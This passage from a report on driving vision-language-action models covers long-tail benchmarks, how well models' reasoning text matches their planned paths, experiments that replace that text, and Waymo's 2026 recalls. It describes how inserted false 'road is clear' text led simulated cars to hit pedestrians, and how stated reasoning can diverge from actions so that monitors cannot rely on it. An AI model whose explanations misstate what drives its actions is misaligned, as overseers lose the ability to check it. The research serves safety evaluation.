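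In a trial on 6.4 million miles of logs, the rules selected 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them. The miles they kept were about 0.03% of the total, or one in 3,000. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page for a competition using the dataset, gives 0.003%, but the trial's figures support the higher number. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four such miles, so many of these scenes are probably much more common than a burning vehicle.

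For each scored scene, an existing model generated up to 64 possible paths. Trained raters chose three and marked them out of 10. They deducted 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency, with further deductions possible for a path with several faults. A tested model's path earns points for being close to one of these three:

score = *r* × 0.1<sup>max(*d* − 1, 0)</sup>

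Here *r* is the rating of the reference path, and *d* is the distance from that path divided by the tolerance, in whichever direction gives the larger value. At 40 km/h or more, the tolerance after five seconds is 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres to the side. A path 2.7 metres to the side of a reference path with a perfect rating has a *d* of 1.5 and scores 3.2 at that moment. The final score uses the best-matching reference, averages the results at three and five seconds, and is never below 4, even for a path that turns right when every reference turns left.

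Deviations within the tolerance don't lower the score, so a car could be seven metres past the point where it should have stopped and still score 10. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) found that some unsafe paths from strong planners received perfect scores. In one scene, neither the planned path nor the reference path rated 10 yields to a cyclist, although the human driver did. In another, the planned path heads towards the edge of the road.

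*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) has the best published score, 8.135. Its method leaves NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 unchanged and adjusts how strongly the reasoning guides each step of generating the path. *DriveMA* (2026) is second with 8.079.

| Method | Uses a language model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | No | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | No | 7.717 |
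| HMVLM | Yes | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | No | 7.779 |
| Poutine | Yes | 7.986 |
| DriveMA-4B | Yes | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted guidance | Yes | 8.135 |

Systems with language models take the top three places, but AutoVLA, which also uses one, scored below two methods that don't. The training reward may explain some of the difference. AutoVLA's reinforcement learning rewarded closeness to the human driver's path, while Poutine's and DriveMA's rewarded the rater score. Xu and colleagues conclude that rewarding the score used for evaluation works better. This is probably true, but the model also learns any errors in that score. Without reinforcement learning, *NativeDrive* (2026) reached 7.86, the highest score among the methods it compared.

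All these scores are open-loop, so they don't show what would happen after the first five seconds, or how other drivers would respond.

### KITScenes LongTail

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) compare a model's path with both its reasoning text and good driving. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, has 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. It includes road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h, along with some ordinary junctions. Each scenario has an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right".

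Their multi-maneuver score compares the planned path with three reference paths for each scenario and starts from the closest one.

| Closest reference path | Points |
|---|---|
| The expert driver's path | 10 |
| The same manoeuvre, 20% too fast or too slow | 7 |
| A reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction | 4 |
| None is close enough | 3.5 |
| Leaving the road without crashing | 1 |
| Crashing | 0 |

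A path loses points as it departs from the reference, and up to 2 more if it is jerky or winding. It scores 0 if it doesn't fit how the car was already moving. Because there are only three references, a path into a barrier could score 3.5 if none of them shows that crash.

To check the score, Wagner and colleagues applied it to simulated scenes driven by another model, SimLingo, and compared the results with closed-loop driving scores. The correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for distance from the expert's path (negative because a larger distance is worse). The new score tracks closed-loop results more closely than distance does, but it accounts for only about 35% of their variation. The check also used only one driving model in a simulator, so the correlation may differ for other models or on real footage.

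None of the models in the next table had trained on this dataset.

| Model | Type | Average score | Average distance from expert's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Conventional | 3.29 | 10.9 m |
| DMAD | Conventional | 3.52 | 10.0 m |
| Epona | Predicts future video | 2.74 | 17.7 m |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning | 3.13 | 22.1 m |
| OneVL | Reasoning | 3.91 | 3.7 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning | 4.69 | 3.3 m |
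| Alpamayo 2 Super | Reasoning | 5.06 | 2.5 m |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes than conventional planners do. Three of the four reasoning models did, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below both conventional planners. Even the best result, Alpamayo 2's median score of 3.5, is poor, because a path that matches none of the references gets the same score.

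More training data and a larger model could explain much of Alpamayo 2's advantage over UniAD. UniAD was trained on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 short scenes in which cars almost always drive straight or make regular turns, and never go much above 60 km/h. Alpamayo 2 has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 115,000 hours of video, so it would probably do better on a German motorway at 110 km/h even without reasoning.

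However, driving data can't be the whole explanation. Given a single front-facing image, the car's past path and the instruction, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05, well above UniAD. This suggests that general training helps, though the model's scale may also matter. Separating these causes would require models of the same size, trained on the same driving data, with and without language, but Wagner and colleagues tested only existing models.

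### Whether the path follows the words

The main subject of their study was reasoning-action agreement, the share of stated actions that match the planned path. They divided each five-second plan into the first three seconds and the last two, with one steering action and one speed action in each part. A small language model matched the reasoning text to fixed categories such as "decelerate slightly" or "steer to the left". Simple rules then classified the path. For example, below 60 km/h, a path that ends 0.5 to 1.5 metres to the left counts as steering slightly left.

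All four actions matched in only 3 to 50% of scenarios, depending on the model. The table compares the score of each model's own path with the score of a path the researchers computed from its stated actions alone, using standard equations for how a car moves. The last column shows how often the path computed from the stated actions scored higher, excluding ties.

| Model | All four actions match | Score of own path | Score of stated actions | Stated actions better |
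|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 38% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 68% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 61% |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85% |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86% |
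| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 80% |

Requiring all four actions to match is strict. Scored individually, Alpamayo 2's stated actions matched its path 56% of the time. That rises to 67% if either of the two closest categories counts, so about a quarter of the mismatches were near misses. NVIDIA reported 83% for Alpamayo-R1, but that was a different model, tested on different scenes with a different check. Alpamayo's text usually gives one decision and its cause, so the classifier may sometimes have had to infer a steering action from a sentence about braking.

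High agreement between a model's text and its planned path isn't always a good sign. Cosmos-Reason2, which had the highest agreement, often copied the car's past path instead of planning a new one. When it did, Wagner and colleagues substituted a path straight ahead at constant speed, which would agree with any text that proposed continuing as before. Mismatches also occurred when three general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese, with all four actions matching in 21 to 42% of scenarios.

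For eight of the ten models, converting the model's stated actions into a path gave a better result than the path the model produced itself. Wagner and colleagues describe these models as "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder". That description fits AutoVLA and Molmo2-ER well, but some of the gain surely comes from the conversion itself. The researchers tuned the conversion on expert driving from the same dataset, so it produces smooth paths of about the right size, while several of these models have to write out 25 pairs of coordinates as text.

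The conversion also limits how well a model's words can score. When Wagner and colleagues converted the expert driver's own actions, the result scored only 5.93, because a few coarse commands can't reproduce a precise path. This limit may explain some or all of the 0.37 points that Alpamayo 2 lost. The Alpamayo models' words may therefore be better than their scores in the table indicate, and part of the lead held by the weaker models' words may come from the conversion.

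### Removing and corrupting the reasoning

If the path depended on the reasoning text, removing the text should change the driving. Wagner and colleagues either hid the reasoning text from the part of the model that generates the path or stopped the model from writing any.

| Model | Score with reasoning | Score without |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 5.06 | 5.10 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 |
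| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 |

The changes were small, and three of the four models did slightly better without reasoning. The text that Alpamayo 2 writes while driving therefore can't explain its lead over UniAD. NVIDIA did find that reasoning text reduced Alpamayo-R1's path error by 12% on hard scenes, but it compared models it had trained differently, while Wagner and colleagues removed the text from models already trained to write it. Learning to explain driving decisions may improve a model's internal state, which would still help without the written explanation.

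In the second test, the researchers increased the randomness of the two Alpamayo models' text until it became a jumble of unrelated words and symbols. Agreement fell sharply, but the driving score fell much less, probably because the models were planning mainly from the images, which the path generator can use directly. The researchers couldn't run this test fairly on the other two models. AutoVLA uses the same randomness setting for its text and its path, and OneVL plans from internal reasoning that it generates before the readable text, so corrupting the text can't affect its path.

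### Whether faulty common sense is the main fault

Two findings are evidence against faulty common sense as the main cause of bad driving, at least for these models on these scenes. First, in most of the models the stated plan was better than the path, which suggests that they often identified roughly the right action but failed to turn it into a path. If common sense were the main fault, the plan should usually have been as bad as the path. Second, in the Alpamayo models the path was often better than the text, so a wrong inference in the text need not lead to bad driving. The dashcam results also suggest a different fault, since many of those descriptions omitted the hazard altogether.

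However, the evidence against it is limited. Few of the scenarios seem designed to make common sense misleading, as it is when a closed lane looks nearly normal. In snow, darkness or roadworks, the obvious advice to slow down is usually right. The score also doesn't measure reasons, so a model that brakes for an invented pedestrian gets full marks if the expert braked for a real barrier. And the text may differ from the model's internal reasoning, as Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, so a wrong inference could affect the path without appearing in the text.

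When a model's planned path depends only loosely on the text it writes, correct inferences in the text may fail to affect the path, just as wrong ones may. A model may correctly write that a lane is closed and still plan to drive into it. This weakens the developers' case for adding general knowledge, and it means that a run-time monitor can't approve a path based on the explanation that accompanies it.

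### Scenes that nobody collected

Every collection reflects its makers' idea of what is rare. Waymo's rules rely on labels from its perception and prediction software, so they could easily miss a scene the software had misclassified as normal. Gemini can find only the unusual objects it recognises. Manalu and colleagues kept only clips in which the hazard was clear from 16 frames, which excludes the subtlest hazards, and they note that no finite set of videos can cover every hazard.

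Nor do the scores give failure rates per mile. A score of 8.135 on WOD-E2E is an average over eleven categories, each with equal weight however often it occurs on the road. It doesn't mean that the car drives safely in 81% of them. A failure rate would require two numbers for each kind of scene:

failures per mile = sum over all kinds of (scenes per mile × chance of failure in each)

Suppose a car meets one kind of scene every 3,000 miles and fails in 1% of them, and meets another kind every million miles and fails in half of them. The first kind causes a failure every 300,000 miles and the second every two million. A test with equal numbers of both would show a failure rate of about 25%, almost all of it from the second kind, which causes fewer failures on the road. An estimate of the car's overall failure rate on the road also has to include the kinds of scene that nobody has collected,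 for which both the frequency and the failure rate are unknown.

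## Experiments that change the model's reasoning text

Suppose a car brakes on an empty street just after its driving model writes that a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb. The false sentence may have caused the braking. Alternatively, a shadow in the camera image could have led the model to write the sentence and, separately, led its path generator to slow the car. In that case, the car would have braked whatever the model wrote.

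When a model describes a scene in text before the car acts, the text can look like reasoning even if a separate planner chose the path. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat this as the core risk of such text in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey from NVIDIA.

### Why correlation is not enough

The correlation between text and path can be strong. *Lost in Fog* (2026) corrupted the camera images given to Alpamayo-R1. When the corruption changed the model's explanation, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. This could happen because the text steers the car, or because heavier corruption disturbs the text and the path independently. Under severe noise the path moved by 8.6 metres even when the explanation didn't change, so the images can affect the path without acting through the text.

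To separate the two explanations, researchers replace the text and keep everything else the same. If *x* is everything the model receives (the images, the car's recent motion and any instructions), *c* is the text it wrote and *c*′ is the replacement, then

effect of the words = distance between path(*x*, *c*′) and path(*x*, *c*)

Because *x* is the same in both, a shadow in the image can't have caused the difference. Researchers also have to reuse the random numbers that Alpamayo's path generator starts from.

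### VLADriveBench

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber, 2026) tested ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in this way, using the open driving simulator CARLA. Each scenario had one feature that mattered (a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign), with clear weather and no other traffic. The pedestrian might stand in the car's lane 50 metres ahead, walk along it, or cross the road. Each model drove each scenario three times.

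The models first wrote their own text. Three language models labelled each text by majority vote, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on a sample of 200. The table gives the percentage of texts that contained a hallucination when the car was more than 20 metres, 10 to 20 metres, and less than 10 metres from the feature, in that order.

| Feature | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
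|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the lane | 72 / 60 / 50 | 21 / 20 / 19 | 19 / 18 / 17 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 36 / 55 / 32 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
| Stopped car in the lane | 31 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / too few |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 31 / 39 / 2 | 0 / 40 / 35 | 1 / 12 / 22 |
| Red light | 9 / 2 / 14 | 14 / 18 / 6 | 11 / 11 / 4 |
| Green light | 22 / 12 / 7 | 8 / 18 / 4 | 8 / 15 / 2 |
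| Stop sign | 27 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

ORION's hallucinations were mostly nonexistent vehicles. Its hallucination rates would be higher if Nguyen and colleagues had counted a phantom car that it repeatedly placed 30 metres ahead. The Alpamayo models did worst with the car in the next lane. When they got it wrong, they usually described the stationary car as doing something, such as overtaking. This is a wrong inference about an object the model had seen, and Alpamayo 1.5 made it more often as the car got closer.

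ORION's text nevertheless looked like a better guide to its driving than Alpamayo 1.5's. Nguyen and colleagues checked whether each model's text and path agreed on speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. ORION's agreement rate was between 74 and 100% at every distance in every scenario. Alpamayo 1.5's rate fell to 47% close to a crossing pedestrian and to 13% at medium range from a car blocking its lane, largely because it had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for slowing down.

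Before replacing any text, the researchers checked that the procedure itself didn't change the path. They removed the model's own text, reinserted it using the same steps, and compared the resulting path with the original. The two paths were identical for the Alpamayo models and differed by less than two millimetres for ORION, so any larger change must come from the new words.

### ORION and the shuffled words

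Nguyen and colleagues took a text that ORION had written when it braked and inserted it at every step of a drive along an empty street. This shortened the distance the model planned to travel over the next three seconds in 82% of steps, by 0.437 metres on average. Randomly shuffling the words into nonsense shortened the distance in 81% of steps, by 0.429 metres. Replacing every word with "depicts", which appeared in all of ORION's texts on this street, shortened it by 0.846 metres.

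The original text described a clear road with one car in the distance and recommended keeping the same speed. Inserting text that called for braking made the car go faster. When the inserted text described a pedestrian in the lane ten metres ahead and told the car to stop, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second. Text about a red light also raised its speed.

So ORION's high agreement came from the images, which influenced its text and path separately. Its single planning token also implies less than it seemed to, because the language model reads the images again, along with its own text, when it produces the token. The token can therefore carry what the cameras show even if the text is wrong.

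ORION's text can still affect its driving, but in a way that nobody could predict from reading it. Three repetitions of "depicts" made the path longer, and 150 repetitions cut the car's average speed to 3.53 metres per second. ORION's training data came from CARLA, so an unfamiliar simulator can't be the cause of these effects.

### False text in Alpamayo 1.5

The meaning of the reasoning text changed the path Alpamayo 1.5 planned. On the same empty street, text about a pedestrian blocking the lane shortened the next two seconds of the path by 0.35 metres, and text about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text describing a clear road and telling the car to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The differences grew when the car drove the planned paths. After 5.9 seconds of text about a stationary car, it was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been (95% confidence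 interval 17.1 to 23.0).

In Alpamayo-R1, the same two warnings shortened the path by only 4 and 7 centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewarded Alpamayo 1.5 for matching its path to its text. The released version of Alpamayo-R1 was not trained with reinforcement learning. Their explanation is plausible, but Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger backbone and more training data, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect.

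On an empty suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while its unedited reasoning text described speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced that text with an instruction to accelerate because the road was clear, the model completed the route every time. Because the new text also told the model to accelerate, the result doesn't prove that the hallucinations alone had stopped the car. Still, it comes closest of these experiments to showing a hallucination affecting how the car drives.

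The reverse error, overlooking something real, is more dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the road and kept inserting claims that the road was clear.

| Obstacle | With the model's own text | With false "road is clear" text |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | Stopped in every trial | Hit the pedestrian in 4 of 4 trials |
| Pedestrian in the centre of the lane | Stopped in every trial | Hit the pedestrian in 3 of 4 trials |
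| Stopped car filling the lane | Stopped in every trial | Stopped in every trial |

They infer that text can override the images when an obstacle is hard to see but not when it dominates the view. With only four trials per obstacle, a split as uneven as 4 of 4 against 0 of 4 would occur about 3% of the time even if the type of obstacle made no difference, and one as uneven as 3 of 4 against 0 of 4 about 14% of the time. The two pedestrian results are effectively the same. A car and a pedestrian also differ in ways other than visibility.

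CARLA's graphics look unlike the real footage on which NVIDIA trained Alpamayo. The model probably interprets them less accurately and relies more on its reasoning text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of its responses as an upper limit. They expect the direction of the responses to be the same on real roads. Rare scenes, which matter most for this report, also differ from the training data, so the model's responses in them may be closer to that limit than its responses in ordinary driving.

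The crash trials also required the same false text at every step. In normal use, the model writes new text each time it plans, so a single mistaken sentence might disappear before it causes harm. At the closed lane, however, the model may well keep writing "open".

### The same test on real footage

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, removed the main weakness of the simulator tests by giving the Alpamayo models real driving footage in their usual format. They edited the models' text in five ways. Since a path might shift slightly after any rewording, they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

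effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after the paraphrase

The table gives the average effect in metres over the whole path. For scale, the last row shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked out the cameras. ORION's results come from a different dataset than the other models' results.

| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
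| Delete the text | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.178 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.194 |
| Insert the decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Rewrite the decision as a different one | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 | −0.018 |
| Negate the decision | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Blank out the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

These results agree with VLADriveBench's findings on both models. ORION reacted mainly to whether it had any proper text, and reversing the decision in the text moved its path no more than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo 1.5 reacted to the meaning, but the three edits that changed the meaning moved its path only 14 to 19% as far as blanking out the cameras did, so on real roads the images still matter much more than the words. These distances don't show how many of the new paths were unsafe.

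The first row helps to explain why earlier tests showed so little effect. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had almost no effect, just as hiding the reasoning barely changed its score on KITScenes LongTail. Without text, the model plans from the images, which usually lead to much the same path as a true description would. A false description leads to a different path, so a test that only removes the text can't measure how much harm a hallucination would do.

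Manalu and colleagues also changed the images. They erased the object that a model had given as the reason for its action from the camera frames, then ran the model again. In every case they inspected, the new text no longer mentioned the object, which suggests that the text depends on the images when the object is real. The method can't test imaginary objects, because there is nothing to erase. The path also didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left, but its path stayed about the same.

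When Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly less than half. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. This is the most puzzling result, because the model whose text matched its path more often was again the one less affected by changes to the text's meaning.

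Part of Alpamayo's poor result may come from the measure Manalu and colleagues used, which considered only the side on which the path ended. On a right-hand bend, a car that moves half a metre left within its lane will still end up to the right of where it started. Their examples from Alpamayo are small nudges around trucks and barriers. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) found that automatic judges spotted mismatches better when they knew where the path lay relative to the lane.

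### Studies that find a weaker link

*CausalDriveBench* reports that the reasoning text of Alpamayo 1.5 is "functionally decorative", which contradicts both of these studies. In a scene where the car was accelerating straight through a green light, the researchers replaced the model's text with five incompatible alternatives: caution because a pedestrian was approaching the crossing, emergency braking for a red light, accelerating through, turning left and turning right. All five produced nearly the same path. The paths still didn't diverge when the researchers also hid the images and the car's past motion.

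The choice of scene could explain part of the disagreement. A green light, an open junction and a car already gathering speed make the right action fairly clear, and VLADriveBench also found no effect when the view was unambiguous. But this can't explain why the text made no difference when the model had no other information. The replacement text may not have reached the path generator. In another model, OpenREAD, the paths spread out once the images were hidden, so the procedure worked there, but CausalDriveBench describes no check that it worked for Alpamayo 1.5. One scene without that check is weak evidence against results from 349 recorded events and a control that reinserted the model's own text.

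CausalDriveBench provides broader evidence from prompts that described a change to the scene, such as a person stepping onto the crossing. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34%. This ordering is consistent with VLADriveBench's results. The two benchmarks measure different things, though, because CausalDriveBench changed the question put to the model rather than its reasoning, and the cameras still showed the original scene. A model arguably should ignore a sentence about a pedestrian when its cameras show an empty crossing.

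Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, measured agreement between a model's text and its path in much rarer situations. They separate functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. In 200 samples, reinforcement learning often improved an Alpamayo model's path while its text stayed the same or got worse. They then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to add hazards to 66 real scenes from Germany, including fires on the road, vehicles driving the wrong way and falling cyclists. Gemini also judged whether each model's text and path responded properly to the hazards.

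| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both, and for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Planner trained to reduce path error | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner trained for consistent reasoning | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

The models did very poorly on the kind of scene that developers added language models to handle. They usually failed by overlooking the hazard, which is a failure to detect an object rather than a failure of common-sense reasoning. Foutter and colleagues report that their consistency training gave a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, but this means about five scenes instead of three. Generated images were new to all of the models, and Foutter and colleagues present the scores only as a rough indication.

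This study and VLADriveBench can both be right about Alpamayo 1.5 because they measure different things. Foutter and colleagues didn't replace any text, so their low scores show that the words and the path rarely both responded properly, but don't show that the words have no influence. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The text might have contributed to the steering without being enough to make the car brake.

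Scene difficulty may also matter. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered single steps in a text-only language model's reasoning and found that task difficulty was the main influence on how far the error carried through to the answer. If driving models behave similarly, tests on easy junctions will understate how much the models rely on their reasoning text in rare scenes. Nobody has yet run the replacement test on a large set of rare scenes, which would be the most useful next experiment.

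### When text should steer the car

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in letting the model's text steer the car. The text then helps explain the car's behaviour, but its errors can affect the driving. Removing the text's influence keeps those errors out of the driving, but it also wastes any useful general knowledge in the text, and an engineer who reads the text after a crash learns nothing about the cause. ORION has both problems, since its text explains little and can still change the car's speed.

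Reasoning text that affects a model's actions also lets a person or a monitor correct those actions by changing the text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a robot-arm model whose reasoning can be read and replaced before the robot moves. Such correction works only if the text affects the action, which means that changing the text can also corrupt the action.

Whether steering text makes the car safer depends on how often it is right when the images alone would lead to a different plan. Suppose that the two conflict in a share *d* of scenes, that exactly one of them is right each time, and that the text is right in a share *q* of those conflicts. If the path follows the text with probability *w*, then compared with ignoring the text,

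change in the failure rate = *w* × *d* × (1 − 2*q*)

For example, if they conflict in 10% of rare scenes and the path follows the text half the time, text that is right in 60% of the conflicts lowers the failure rate by one percentage point. Text that is right in 40% of them raises it by one point. The more often the path follows the text, the larger the effect in either direction. In effect, the developers claim that *q* is high in rare scenes, but it could be very low at a closed lane that looks open.

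None of these experiments measured *q*. The closest figure comes from KITScenes LongTail, where Alpamayo 1.5's stated actions beat its path in 46% of scenarios, though converting the words into a path may have lowered that figure. The formula also counts every failure equally. Hitting a pedestrian because of a false "road is clear" is far worse than braking for an invented pedestrian, so a developer could reasonably let the text slow the car but not cancel braking that is warranted by the images.

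In one study, the reasoning text contained many errors that could carry over into the driving. Yu and colleagues examined 150 texts that Alpamayo 1.5 wrote in scenes reconstructed from real drives and judged 50 unreliable. Of those 50, 43 made a claim about the scene that was false or that the images didn't support. The model wrote reliable text in 40 of 52 texts about following another vehicle but in only 16 of 42 about changing lanes, where it has to work out the road layout or judge a gap. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these aren't rates for ordinary driving.

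Alpamayo 1.5's path didn't consistently follow reliable text either. In 26 of the 100 cases with reliable text, the path didn't match it, and 7 of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74. Letting text influence the path therefore brings Alpamayo 1.5 some of the risk without the full benefit.

Developers can train a model so that its reasoning text matches its path more closely, but this may make the path less accurate. On German roads, the planner that Foutter and colleagues trained for consistent reasoning had a path error about 4% higher than the one trained only to reduce path error. They acknowledge that a model could learn to write perfectly consistent text while choosing its path some other way, so only a replacement test could confirm that the training had worked.

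CausalDriveBench raises a more serious possibility, that rewarding a model for agreement between its text and its path may erode the general knowledge the text was included to draw on. Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with such a reward, answered 36.9% of the benchmark's questions about cause and effect correctly, while Cosmos-Reason 2, a general model from the family on which NVIDIA built it, answered 70.6%. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 percentage points below its general-purpose counterpart. The researchers suspect that the agreement reward tied Alpamayo's reasoning to typical driving and made it worse at answering questions about anything unusual. However, they compared only three training methods and didn't retrain any model to test the idea.

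## What robotaxi recalls show and do not show

Outsiders can't change a robotaxi's reasoning text to test whether the car would still have braked, so they have to rely on recall reports, letters from regulators, news stories and videos. Waymo is the best company to study because it runs a large driverless fleet and has said that its foundation model includes a vision-language model, which advises the fast driving software. But the public reports of its failures don't identify the component at fault. None of the incidents below is a documented hallucination, and some may have had nothing to do with a language model.

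The recalls are still useful evidence, because many involve scenes where general knowledge should help, such as a line of cones or an officer directing traffic. They also show what happened after Waymo tried to fix a problem.

### Finding the part that failed

When a car drives into a closed lane, at least three different faults could be responsible.

| Fault | At a closed lane | What the car's logs would show |
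|---|---|---|
| Missed cue | The software doesn't detect the cones | Cones visible in the video but absent from the list of objects |
| Wrong inference | The software detects the cones but treats the lane as open | Cones in the list of objects, lane marked as open |
| Wrong action | The software treats the lane as closed but enters it anyway | Lane marked as closed, planned path going into it |

All three look the same to an observer, but they need different remedies. A VLM's general knowledge could correct a wrong inference, but it would do little to fix a planner that doesn't act on correct conclusions. Even the logs might not show which of the three occurred, because Waymo's software uses embeddings as well as a list of objects. It could respond to cones that it never listed, or act on a conclusion that it never recorded.

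To attribute the failure to the language model, investigators would also need the model's output and the time it reached the planner. They could then replay the sensor recording without that output. If the simulated car stayed out of the lane, incorrect output would be the likely cause. This test wouldn't reveal an error that the onboard model had learned from a larger teacher model.

Recall reports give little detail about what failed. Manufacturers write them and file them with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In its reports on construction zones, school buses and floods, Waymo listed the whole automated driving system as the component and left the cause field blank.

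NHTSA can demand more detail. In December 2025 it wrote to Waymo about school buses (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025), asking for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until 30 seconds after it. Waymo also had to show the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, synchronised with the video, and explain the software's decisions. These records and explanations should often be enough to tell the three faults apart.

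The letter also asked about remote assistance, which raises the further possibility that a human worker told the car to go. It didn't specifically ask for a language model's output, although its request for any "other elements" that influenced a decision could cover that.

### Closed lanes and construction zones

Waymo's cars entered closed lanes or construction zones on freeways at least 24 times in 2026. The spring figures below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the autumn figures come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

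| Date in 2026 | Entries | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April, Phoenix | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
| 18 May, San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then updated the software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | 3 | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 cars |

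In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs for a closed ramp. Waymo writes that the cars "did not recognize" the signs, which sounds as if the software failed to detect them, but it could also have detected a sign without determining that it applied to that ramp at that time. The software's list of detected objects, with any text it had read from the sign, would show which of these happened.

In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones that separated them from a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. That wording allows for either fault or both, and the seven cars needn't all have failed in the same way. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. This fits the first explanation, since a car might cross the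 cones to avoid merging traffic, but a car that had misunderstood the cones might behave in much the same way. To tell which fault occurred, investigators would need to know whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car crossed the cones, and how the planner had rated the alternatives.

The June recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more priority over other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which is sensible even when the chance of a closed lane is small. Other measures depended less on the car's understanding of the scene. Waymo improved how it identified planned construction zones in advance and let remote staff do more if a car entered one. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

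Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the 6 November update was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that were marked as closed with cones. These are probably the three cars that California's Department of Motor Vehicles reported in a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

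The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The software may have treated them like ordinary slow vehicles, which drivers usually overtake. It may also have failed to identify them as police cars, or identified them but planned a bad path. Its labels for the vehicles and its predictions of their movements would help to distinguish these explanations.

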